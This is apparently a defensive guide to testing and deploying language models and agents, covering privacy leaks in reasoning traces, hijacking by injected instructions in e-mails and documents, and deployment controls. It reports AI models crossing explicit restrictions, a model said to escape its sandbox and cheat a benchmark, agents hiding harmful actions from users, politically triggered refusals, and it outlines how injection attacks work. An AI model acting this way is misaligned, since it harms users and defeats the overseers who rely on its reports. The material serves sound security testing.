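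Later studies have found the same problem in other models. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) compared six open and closed models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction raised the average rate at which the models repeated personal data from 52.3% to 86.3%. But the prompts asked for the data directly, and the instruction also required the models to list their steps, so the study probably overstates the effect in ordinary use.

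*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) used a setting closer to the insurer's. The model acted as an assistant for an organisation such as a hospital or health insurer. Its instructions contained three invented records, one about the user and two about other people, and a rule against revealing the other people's data. All four model families that could reason sometimes revealed protected data only in the trace, in 3% to 49% of complete replies depending on the model.

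With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3 8B leaked protected data in 42% of its answers, down from 55% with reasoning off. Including leaks in the reasoning trace raised the figure to 65%, so the model exposed more data overall.

Sometimes a refusal revealed private information. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. It usually answered "no" for the others without a diagnosis, so a refusal suggested that the person had one. A filter that searches replies for names or policy numbers would have missed this leak.

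These results make it unwise to put several customers' records in a prompt and trust the model not to reveal one customer's data to another. Apertus 70B, a Swiss open-weight model, revealed another person's data in only 4% of direct requests when its reasoning was off, but in 95% of one kind of indirect request. The insurer should check who the user is before the model runs, and give the model only the records that user is allowed to see.

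### Whether instructions or training can fix traces

The evidence on privacy instructions is mixed. Otroshi Shahreza told models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning, but this didn't significantly reduce trace-only leaks in any of them. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) finds that prompts help stronger reasoning models protect privacy, while weaker ones need further training. The two studies used different models and tests, so an organisation would need to test the instruction on its own model before relying on it.

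Training seems more promising. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (Puerto, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained six small models to follow general instructions about how to reason, such as writing in bullet points. The training examples had nothing to do with privacy, but scores on two privacy tests rose by an average of about 22 and 23 points. The models sometimes became less useful at their tasks.

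Another option is to replace personal data in the trace before the model writes its answer. When Green and colleagues automated this, the privacy of the answers improved by about 3 points, but their usefulness fell by about 8. The loss outweighs the gain if the aim is only to protect the answer, but the method may be worthwhile if many people can read the traces.

### Private records in fine-tuned weights

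If the insurer fine-tunes a model on its customers' records, the weights may then contain a copy of some of that data. Ahrend and colleagues cite earlier research in which models repeated personal information memorised in training. Microsoft's backdoor scanner also relies on models' tendency to repeat memorised training data.

If the insurer publishes the weights, anyone can query the model as often as they like, and the insurer can't recall the copies. The insurer should therefore treat a model trained on confidential records as confidential, even though fine-tuning doesn't make a model memorise every record and an outsider may not know what to ask for. The same applies to an adapter (a small file of additional weights that changes how a model behaves) from the same training.

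An insurer that wants to share its model can reduce the risk by training on invented records, or by removing names and other identifying details from real ones and then testing whether the finished model can reproduce what remains. Passing that test doesn't rule out a leak, because a different question might draw out a record that the testers missed.

### Deciding what to send and what to keep

The most dependable protection is to leave out data that the model doesn't need. A model drafting a reply about a late payment probably doesn't need the customer's name, policy number or medical history. The insurer's software can replace the name and number with placeholders before sending the prompt, then restore them in the reply. The real values can't appear in the trace because the model never receives them.

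Automatic masking will miss some details. Ahrend and colleagues compared several ways of detecting personal data, including fixed patterns and a second language model, and none worked best for every model. Fixed patterns are good at finding things like e-mail addresses, but a description of an unusual accident may identify a customer without containing her name. In such cases, the insurer may need a person to check the text or a model that runs in-house.

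The insurer should set separate retention periods for traces and final replies. It might need to keep a reply for years as part of the customer's file, but it seldom has a reason to keep the trace that long. Deleting every trace immediately, however, could make it harder for staff to investigate mistakes and notice when a model ignores a restriction. A reasonable compromise is to keep traces for a few days or weeks, apply the same limit to backups and monitoring tools, and let only a few people read them.

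Old traces should also stay out of later turns of a conversation. Otroshi Shahreza tested conversations in which another person's record was no longer in the prompt but remained in an earlier trace. The small model Olmo 3 7B Think repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 such conversations. A record removed from the database or the prompt can therefore still leak if the software keeps feeding the model its earlier reasoning.

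The insurer should block outbound connections from a self-hosted server by default and allow only those the task requires. For incoming connections, *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a study of exposed internet devices, recommends configuring the model software to accept requests only from its own machine where possible. Staff who need remote access should use a private network or a gateway that requires a login. The insurer can check these restrictions by trying to reach the server from outside and by looking for connection attempts that its firewall blocked.

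If another company runs the model, the insurer has to put these limits in the contract. The contract should specify which data the host may log, including traces, how long it may keep each kind, and who may read it. It should also forbid training on the data without permission, name the subcontractors and storage locations, and require the host to report breaches and, where the law allows, government demands for data. The insurer should ask for evidence that the host has applied the agreed settings to the insurer's account, because a contractual right to zero retention doesn't ensure that the setting is switched on.

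## Testing how the model behaves as an agent with tools

If the insurance company connects its self-hosted model to the complaints mailbox and lets it look up policies and send replies, the model becomes an agent, and anyone who knows the company's e-mail address can send it text. A customer might write about a late payment and add a line asking any program that reads the message to end its reply with a joke about penguins. If the agent does so, the customer has hijacked it.

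The joke is harmless, but an attacker could have used the same line to request another customer's file. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally receive their developer's instructions and outside data as one combined input. The model has to tell from the text which parts are instructions to follow and which are data, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

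An attacker who hijacks an agent usually harms the agent's own user, who asked for something innocent. This differs from criminal misuse, where the user intends to harm someone else. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily prevent hijacking, because the attacker's request may look ordinary. For example, an attacker can steal a file by getting the agent to e-mail it, a task the user might legitimately request.

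### How CAISI tests for hijacking

CAISI built a private benchmark called HijackEval. The model works as an agent in a simulated office, with tools for handling invented e-mails, calendar events and documents. CAISI hides attacks in this material and checks whether the agent carries out the attacker's task, wholly or in part. The main test combines four attacker tasks with three routes (e-mail, calendar event and document), for a total of twelve combinations.

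For each model and each combination, CAISI tries 31 publicly available attacks on a practice set of scenarios, picks the one that works best, and counts how often it succeeds on a separate set. If CAISI chose and scored the attacks on the same scenarios, the best attack would have won partly by luck, and its score would overstate how often an attacker could succeed with it again. In a second test, an automated system searches for new attacks tailored to each model. CAISI runs this search five times per model, on one attacker task and one route.

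According to NIST, CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models had already found that agents built on the most secure one, R1-0528, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The ratio doesn't show how often agents followed such instructions, since it could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that in one set of tests, DeepSeek V3.1 produced phishing e-mails in 48% of hijacking attempts and the leading American model produced none.

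GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. None of the public attacks hijacked it, and it withstood more rounds of the automated search than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed models. The automated search result is less certain because it covers only one task and one route. As in CAISI's refusal tests, only the closed models had system-level safeguards, so some of their lead may come from filters that a company could imitate.

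### Why fixed attacks overstate security

A model can resist every published attack and still be easy to hijack. Its developer may have trained it on those attacks, or the attacks may target weaknesses in older models that this model doesn't share.

CAISI measured the size of this effect in an experiment published in January 2025. It tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, a public hijacking test from ETH Zurich. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for this model using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and Slack settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target's setup. The model is long out of date, but any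 test that uses only old attacks can underestimate a model's vulnerability in the same way.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger and more recent evidence from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one, the agent had to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

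CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers beat every model at least once. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, and the rate for Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers helped to design the contest and write the paper, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the ranking.

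Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions, did not reliably predict how often attacks succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on the test, but attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, attacks succeeded slightly less often against those with higher scores, but the correlation was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who collects attacks from weak models will therefore tend to overestimate a strong model's security.

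Most of the models competed with their reasoning switched off, so the contest is only a rough guide to reasoning models. In the reruns, 30% of the attacks worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on and 35% with it off. The benefit of reasoning may be larger than this difference, because the set included attacks that had already worked on Kimi K2 with reasoning on.

### From a success rate to hijackings per year

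A 5% success rate sounds low, but an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 20, this comes to 64%.

A company also needs to know how often attacks will reach its agent. Suppose the agent reads 2,000 outside documents a day and one in 10,000 contains an attack. It will read an attack about once every five days, or 73 times a year. If 5% of those attacks succeed, attackers will hijack the agent about four times a year.

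| Success rate per attack | Chance of at least one success in 20 tries | Expected hijackings per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.4 |
| 5% | 64% | 4 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 37 |

The last column assumes that the agent works every day of the year, that the share of hostile documents stays constant, and that each hostile document carries one attack about as effective as those in the test. The share of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. A public mailbox might receive a much higher share and an internal archive almost none. A share ten times higher would mean ten times as many expected hijackings. The share may also rise after the first success, since the attacker has reason to reuse an attack that works.

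The column for 20 tries assumes the tries are independent, which is often untrue when an attacker repeats the same attack. CAISI tried five attacker tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every try at every task had been an independent 57% chance, the attacks would almost certainly have succeeded on all five tasks. They didn't, probably because some tasks hardly ever worked. An attacker who varies the attack should get closer to the figures in the table.

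The contest's rates may be too high or too low to use directly in this calculation. Its attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers usually lack. But the rates also include failed attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker would fail less often.

An average success rate also doesn't show how much harm each attack could do. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous e-mail to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The theft succeeded less often than average, but one success would do far more harm than many innocuous e-mails. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious program were serious and often succeeded. The insurer should therefore calculate a separate rate for each kind of harm it fears.

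### Whether the agent keeps to its restrictions

Agents can also do damage with no attacker involved. Irregular's October 2026 study saw a sign of this when GLM-5.3 ignored an explicit ban on reciting code from memory. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests this kind of failure with 30 security tasks that the agent can't complete without crossing a boundary it has been told to respect, so the right response is to stop. Eight models crossed the boundary in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, and the rates differed significantly even between models of very similar ability.

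These rates are upper bounds, because most real tasks can be finished within the rules, which gives an agent less reason to break them. But some cannot, and the insurer could test its agent on one by asking it to settle a complaint that depends on a file it is not allowed to open, then checking whether the agent reports the problem or opens the file.

Task scores don't show whether an agent followed the rules. An agent that fails a restricted task may have obeyed the rule, been unable to do the task, or broken the rule and still failed. *ScopeBench* therefore uses another AI model to read the full record of each run and look for actions outside the boundary. *OctoBench* (2026) similarly checks each run of a programming agent against a list of yes-or-no questions, to detect broken rules even when the result is correct.

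It can be hard to tell whether the model or the test is at fault. Semafor's *Chinese AI model breaks through constraints* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got out of its test environment. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark* reports that the tester blamed the model's missing guardrails, while UK AISI blamed the tester's configuration. CAISI advises testers to close such loopholes and state the rules clearly in the prompt. Otherwise, a bad result may only mean that the agent wasn't told the rules.

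### Whether its code is secure

Agents that write software often make mistakes that can let an attacker in long after the work is finished. In the tests without an attack in *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote secure code in 37 of 75 scenarios, the fewest of the four models tested.

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, is the best-known study of DeepSeek's code. It tests whether political context makes the code less secure. CrowdStrike combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The versions differed only in whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, which had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike sent each combination to R1 five times, for a total of 30,250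 prompts. Another AI model then rated the security of the code from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's ratings of 85 of the answers, the AI judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's code was vulnerable when the prompt mentioned no customer, and 27.2% when the prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Its reasoning trace often contained a detailed plan for the code just before the refusal. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, so the refusals came from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's service.

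CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that training R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content also led the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and that this association affected its programming. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

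The effect is also uncertain. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked out its most striking case. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate of 19%. With 120 other versions compared with the baseline, a few will look worse by luck. CrowdStrike says that several politically sensitive descriptions made a statistically significant difference, which is better evidence than one case, but it gives a rate for only one of them, the control system in Tibet. Press coverage of its earlier work in September, collected in OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), reported nearly twice as many flaws, whereas the increase from 19% to 27.2% is 43%.

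*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes a failed attempt to replicate the study. The researchers compared two of CrowdStrike's triggers with a neutral prompt on 20 tasks, five times each. They also tried simpler yes-or-no grading, tests of general programming ability, and 282 samples from a public security test that doesn't rely on an AI judge. They saw no noticeable difference in any of these.

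The failed replication weakens CrowdStrike's claim but does not refute it. With 100 answers per prompt, the first experiment was more likely to miss a rise from 19% to 27% than to detect it. The team also had no security background and lacked many details of the original design. In one experiment, its judge rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. A web developer who read some of the answers agreed that the code was very insecure.

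Buyers should worry more about that 85% than about the political triggers, even though it comes from a small set of tasks. The gap between it and CrowdStrike's 19% shows how much a rate depends on the tasks and the judge. A company should compare models on its own programming work and grade them all the same way.

### Testing the configuration that will run

Published results can help a company choose which models to test, but they don't replace testing the agent it will use. The insurer should first decide on the exact version of the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt, the reasoning setting and the tools, because changing any of them can change the result. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that the wording of a prompt alone significantly affects how often open models write insecure code. CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and warns that testing through an outside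 host may give different results, especially on security tests.

Even two copies of a model with the same name can behave differently. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. The public version of R1 answered markedly differently from the comparison models, which were mostly Western, but the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. So the insurer can't assume that a result for one copy of R1 applies to another.

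The next step is to build a simulated workplace with invented customers and dummy accounts, so that a successful attack hurts nobody. HijackEval is private, but CAISI has published its improved version of AgentDojo, and Gray Swan has published its contest software. Gray Swan has also released 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on no closed model. Those attacks are a reasonable start, but withstanding them proves little, so someone also needs to try new attacks on the insurer's own setup and adjust them based on what almost works.

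The insurer should repeat each test, because a model can respond differently to the same input. It should record the results for each kind of harm separately, along with the number of tries the attacker had.

Testers need to check what the agent did as well as what it said. In Gray Swan's contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its final reply met the contest's standard for concealing the action. Someone who read only the replies would have missed those cases. CAISI suggests using AI tools to help people find suspicious parts of long records.

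Any change to the weights, precision, prompt, host or tools calls for a new test. A new tool deserves the most attention, because it can give an attacker who hijacks the agent something new to steal or break. Rerunning the old attacks is a quick check for known weaknesses that the change has reopened, but finding new ones requires new attacks.

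## From test results to a decision to deploy

How much evidence an organisation needs before it deploys a model depends on what the model will be able to read and do. Even a badly flawed model can do little harm if it only summarises public web pages on an offline machine, while a much better one with the password to a payroll system can do a lot.

As a hypothetical example, a company that sells payroll software has 200 employees, including 60 programmers. It handles about 12,000 proposed code changes a year and wants a model to check each one for security flaws before a programmer approves it. The company can run an open-weight model on its own server or pay to use a closed model through the provider's service.

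About 1,200 of the changes are to a library the firm publishes, and outsiders can propose some of these. Another 10,200 are to private code. The remaining 600 contain passwords or customers' payroll records, usually in test files, and the firm wants to keep them away from any model.

### Three levels of use

| Level of use | Minimum evidence | What should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated trial on public data | The publisher's identity, matching file hashes, and a machine with no internet connection or company data | A file that doesn't match, or bundled code that nobody has read |
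| Internal work on confidential data | Tests of the exact configuration on the organisation's own tasks, and a record of who can read the prompts, traces and logs, and for how long | A result below a threshold set in advance, or data reaching anyone the organisation hasn't approved |
| Agent that holds credentials or acts on outside systems | New hijacking attempts against the agent's real tools, tests of whether it keeps to its restrictions, and a rehearsed shutdown | Any successful attack whose harm the organisation couldn't undo or afford |

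Each level also requires the evidence for the levels above it in the table. For a closed model, the contract and a check of the account's settings replace the file checks. Buyers will have to gather much of this evidence themselves, because most of the open-weight model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed met none of their proposed evaluation practices.

Good test results alone can't justify the third level. ekr (2026) points out in a working draft on AI security policy that an attacker who can supply a model's input can make it misbehave, and that nobody knows how to eliminate this risk entirely. An agent that withstood every attack in a test may still fail against the next one, so the organisation also has to limit the damage a failure could do.

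The firm's code reviewer belongs at the second level as long as it only writes comments for the programmers. It would move to the third if it could approve changes itself.

### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

Microsoft and NVIDIA's joint paper, which Scovetta announced in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (2026) on 16 October, is for organisations making this kind of decision. It sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking launched alongside the taxonomy, gives examples from each category.

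| Category | Examples of risk types | Importance for the code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with attacks, malicious tool calls | High |
| Data protection | Disclosure of personal data or training data | High |
| Content | Material on self-harm or weapons | Low |
| Human and AI interaction | Deception, flattery | Moderate, since a reviewer that flatters programmers will miss flaws |
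| Bias | Profiling people | Low |

The last column applies the categories to the invented firm. A hospital's chatbot would need quite different priorities. According to Help Net Security, the paper makes the same general point, that risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it.

The paper also advises organisations to establish a model's provenance before testing its behaviour. This order saves work because test results apply only to the file tested. If the firm spent a month testing a model and then found that someone had altered its copy, it would have to start again.

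Microsoft and NVIDIA earn money from the use of open-weight models, so they have a commercial interest in the advice. Microsoft also sells security software, and NVIDIA publishes its own models. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that NVIDIA is expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Both companies also have a political interest, because guidance that helps buyers manage the risks of open-weight models supports the case against restricting their publication. MacCarthy (2026) writes that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude these models, partly because of a campaign that NVIDIA helped to lead.

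These interests are a weak reason to doubt the advice on provenance, which takes little effort to follow and doesn't require either company's products. They are a better reason to question whether every buyer can manage the risks. A bank may have a security team that can check signatures, write new attacks and monitor an agent, but a firm of 200 people may have only two administrators, who already have other work.

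The playbook for the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is more useful on responsibility. The framework is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI systems. The playbook's section on governance covers who is accountable for a system, how much risk the organisation will tolerate, and what it will do if a supplier's system fails. The playbook is much less specific about open-weight models than the Microsoft and NVIDIA paper, and each organisation sets its own risk tolerance.

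The two guides work well together. The firm could follow NIST in naming one person who can stop the deployment and agreeing on thresholds before testing, then follow Microsoft and NVIDIA on the order of the checks. Setting thresholds after testing would be a mistake, because people who have seen the results will be tempted to choose thresholds that their favourite model passes.

### Controls that replace the provider's safeguards

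For self-hosted models, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend several layers of controls that the organisation can update quickly, because corrected weights may arrive long after a new threat appears. Few of these controls have been well measured, and the best figures come from settings unlike the firm's.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from both hijacking and mistakes. The code reviewer needs to read the proposed change and the surrounding code, and to write a comment. It doesn't need passwords or the ability to change anything. These limits don't make an attack less likely to succeed, and the model can still repeat whatever it can read. If the same reviewer could read private code and comment on the public library, an outsider might get it to quote the private code in a public comment. The firm should therefore give the public library a separate reviewer with no access to private code.

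**Isolation** blocks network connections that the task doesn't need. In Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the lack of an internet connection stopped an attempted upload to Beijing. Isolation doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice or damaging systems on its own side of the firewall. RAND also recommends isolating the storage that holds the weights, to protect against theft and tampering. Theft is a small concern for the firm because its model's weights are free to download, but isolated storage makes it harder for someone to swap the file after the firm has checked it.

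**Input and output filters** remove confidential data before the model reads it and block unsuitable replies. DeepSeek's filter cut the share of R1's answers that were unsafe under attack from 85.9% to 4.3%, but the test used harmful questions, so it is weak evidence of how well a filter would catch payroll records in code. Filters that check one message at a time may also miss an attack spread over several. In Cisco's tests of eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and gpt-oss-20b, attacks over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks.

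The invented firm tests its own filter on 300 changes with planted passwords and payroll records, and the filter misses six. At that rate, about 12 of the firm's 600 restricted changes a year would reach the model. Self-hosting would keep those 12 changes on the firm's own server, though the model would still receive them.

**Human approval** is most useful for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a payment or putting new code into service. The approver should see the action itself, because an agent's summary may leave out the harmful part, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies often did in Gray Swan's contest. Approval also becomes less reliable when people have too much to approve. The firm's 12,000 changes come to about 48 per working day, fewer than one for each programmer, so they can reasonably read every change. If the number rose tenfold because agents were writing the code, the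 programmers might approve changes without reading them.

Logging helps the firm find out what happened in an attack and which changes to check again, but it doesn't prevent the attack. The logs are also another store of confidential code, so they need their own access rules and deletion date.

**A way to switch models** protects the firm if its model proves unsafe or stops working. Hugging Face needed one when closed models refused to help it deal with a break-in. The replacement has to pass the same tests beforehand, or the firm will exchange a known problem for an unknown one. For code review, the easiest fallback is to work without a model for a few days, since the programmers and an older scanning program will still check every change. An organisation whose agent answers thousands of customers a day would need a second model ready.

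### The firm's decision

The firm sets its thresholds before testing. Its scanning program already finds half of the known flaws in a collection of old code changes, so the firm requires the model to find at least 60%. Its contracts forbid outside companies from storing payroll data without the customer's approval. Because the filter will miss about 12 restricted changes a year, the firm requires any provider reviewing private code not to keep any of it. If both options pass, the firm will choose the cheaper one.

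All the results below are invented.

| Test | Threshold | Self-hosted open-weight model | Closed service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in 200 flawed changes | At least 60% | 68% | 76% |
| False alarms on 200 sound changes | At most 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Successful hijackings in 300 attempts | At most 10% | 4% | 1% |
| File hashes and signature | All match | All match | Does not apply |
| Unapproved connections in a two-week trial | None | None | Does not apply |
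| Private code kept by an outside company | None | None | Kept for 30 days |
| Cost per year | Decides between options that pass | $85,000 | $22,800 |

The closed service is better at finding flaws, harder to hijack and much cheaper, but it fails the storage test. The firm therefore chooses the open-weight model for private code. With a sample of 200, that model's true detection rate could plausibly be between 61% and 74%, so it passes narrowly.

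The firm chooses the closed service for the public library. Storage doesn't matter because anyone can already read the code, and outsiders can propose changes, so it helps that the service resists attacks better. If 12 of the library's 1,200 yearly changes contained an attack, the firm would expect one to succeed about every two years against the open-weight model and about every eight years against the closed service. Even a successful attack would remove only one of several checks.

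The firm doesn't let either model approve changes. It had decided to allow this only if none of 300 hijacking attempts succeeded, but 12 succeeded against the open-weight model and three against the closed service.

The decision about private code would reverse if the provider agreed to keep nothing and the firm confirmed that this setting was active on its account. The closed service would then pass every test and cost over $60,000 a year less. Without that agreement and confirmation, it would fail the storage test even if it found 95% of the flaws. If the open-weight model had found only 55%, neither option would pass, and the firm should continue to review private code without a model.

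The firm would therefore pay more than $60,000 a year mainly because of about 12 changes that a filter misses. Before it buys the server, it should ask whether programmers could use invented payroll records in their test files. If so, the firm might no longer need the storage rule.

The cost comparison could be very different at a larger company. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the financial company Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers from closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. A company with 60 programmers spreads the cost of a server and the staff to run it over fewer people.

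### Common errors

A safety leaderboard may cover only some of the risks an organisation needs to assess before approving a model. Artificial Analysis' Safety Index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It excludes data privacy, because the right answer depends heavily on context, and leaves malicious tool calls for a future version, so a model's rank gives no information about either. The index also tests open-weight models without outside filters but closed models through their developers' own services. An organisation that adds a good filter to an open-weight model may therefore get better results than the model's score suggests.

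A model's rank can also depend on which danger the test measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has 17 benchmarks, and its designers keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in the hijacking results, attackers compromised Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro. But closed models don't always behave better. In a test of cheating on ordinary tasks, the closed models Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 50.9% and 62.8% of the time.

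Buyers also need to check what a percentage measures before they compare it with their own results. Of single attacks on the firm's open-weight model, 4% succeeded. If attacks were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 46%. The tracker reports this second kind of figure.

Another mistake is to rely on tests of a different version. If the firm tested its model at full precision and then compressed it to fit a cheaper server, a loss of nine percentage points would take it below the 60% threshold. Closed models have a similar problem, because the provider can replace the model after the firm has tested it. Entrepreneur's *Nvidia’s Open Weight Letter Is More About AI Sovereignty Than Anything* counts stability as an advantage of open weights, since the organisation decides when to change them, but notes that compression, software and settings can still affect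 the results.

Self-hosting isn't a sufficient safeguard either. It keeps prompts away from the model's developer, but ekr warns that a local model may still behave maliciously if an untrusted party trained it. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) explains that self-hosted models may also come without a provider's promise to cover losses from harmful, inaccurate or copyright-infringing output. If the organisation's reviewer missed a flaw and a customer sued, the organisation would probably have to pay. A closed service's contract may not cover such a loss either, so the organisation would need to check it before counting this protection as an advantage.

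Paying for a closed model doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. The tests covered help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, a risk that matters less for a code reviewer than hijacking.

Rejecting a model only because of its country of origin can also lead to a poor choice. Cisco points out that NVIDIA built some of its Nemotron models on weights from Alibaba's Qwen. A firm that banned Chinese models but approved every American one could still end up running a model that began in China. *Models Don't Have Passports* (Cisco, 2026) recommends asking suppliers for a list of what went into a model and checking the list with technical tests. Cisco has developed a tool for such tests, but a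 buyer can ask for the list without it.

The law can rule out a model because of where it was developed. According to Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, the US defence act for 2026 bans DeepSeek models from intelligence agencies' systems, and a draft contract clause from March 2026 would require AI supplied under certain government contracts to be developed in the United States. If the payroll firm wanted such a contract, it might have to reject a Chinese model however well the model did in the tests. Where no such rule applies, the country of origin is a reason to test for particular problems, such as code that becomes less secure when the prompt names an American customer.

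### When to review the decision again

The firm should review its decision whenever the evidence no longer describes the system it is running. Changes to the weights, prompt or tools can cause this, and a change in the data can matter just as much. If programmers began using the code reviewer to investigate customers' complaints, it would process far more personal data, even though the model and server were the same.

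Other triggers come from outside the firm. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA's paper advises buyers to track modified versions of their model, the sites that offer it for download, and reports of new vulnerabilities or kinds of misuse. A vulnerability in the software that runs the model may need fixing the same day, but a new variant can wait if the firm isn't using it. The firm should also review its decision if a provider changes its storage terms. In this case, better terms would be a reason to switch to the closed service.

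Some triggers should be numerical thresholds. Every three months, the firm could plant 50 new flaws in old code and stop relying on the model if it found 25 or fewer. A model that still found 68% of flaws on average would score this low less than 1% of the time. If its true rate had fallen to 50%, the firm would detect the drop slightly more than half the time, so it might need two or three rounds to notice a gradual decline. A successful hijacking in real use or the discovery of private code outside the firm should prompt an immediate review.

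The approval should also expire after a set period, perhaps a year, even if none of these things happens. The weights on the firm's server will stay the same during that time, but attackers will learn new ways to exploit them.
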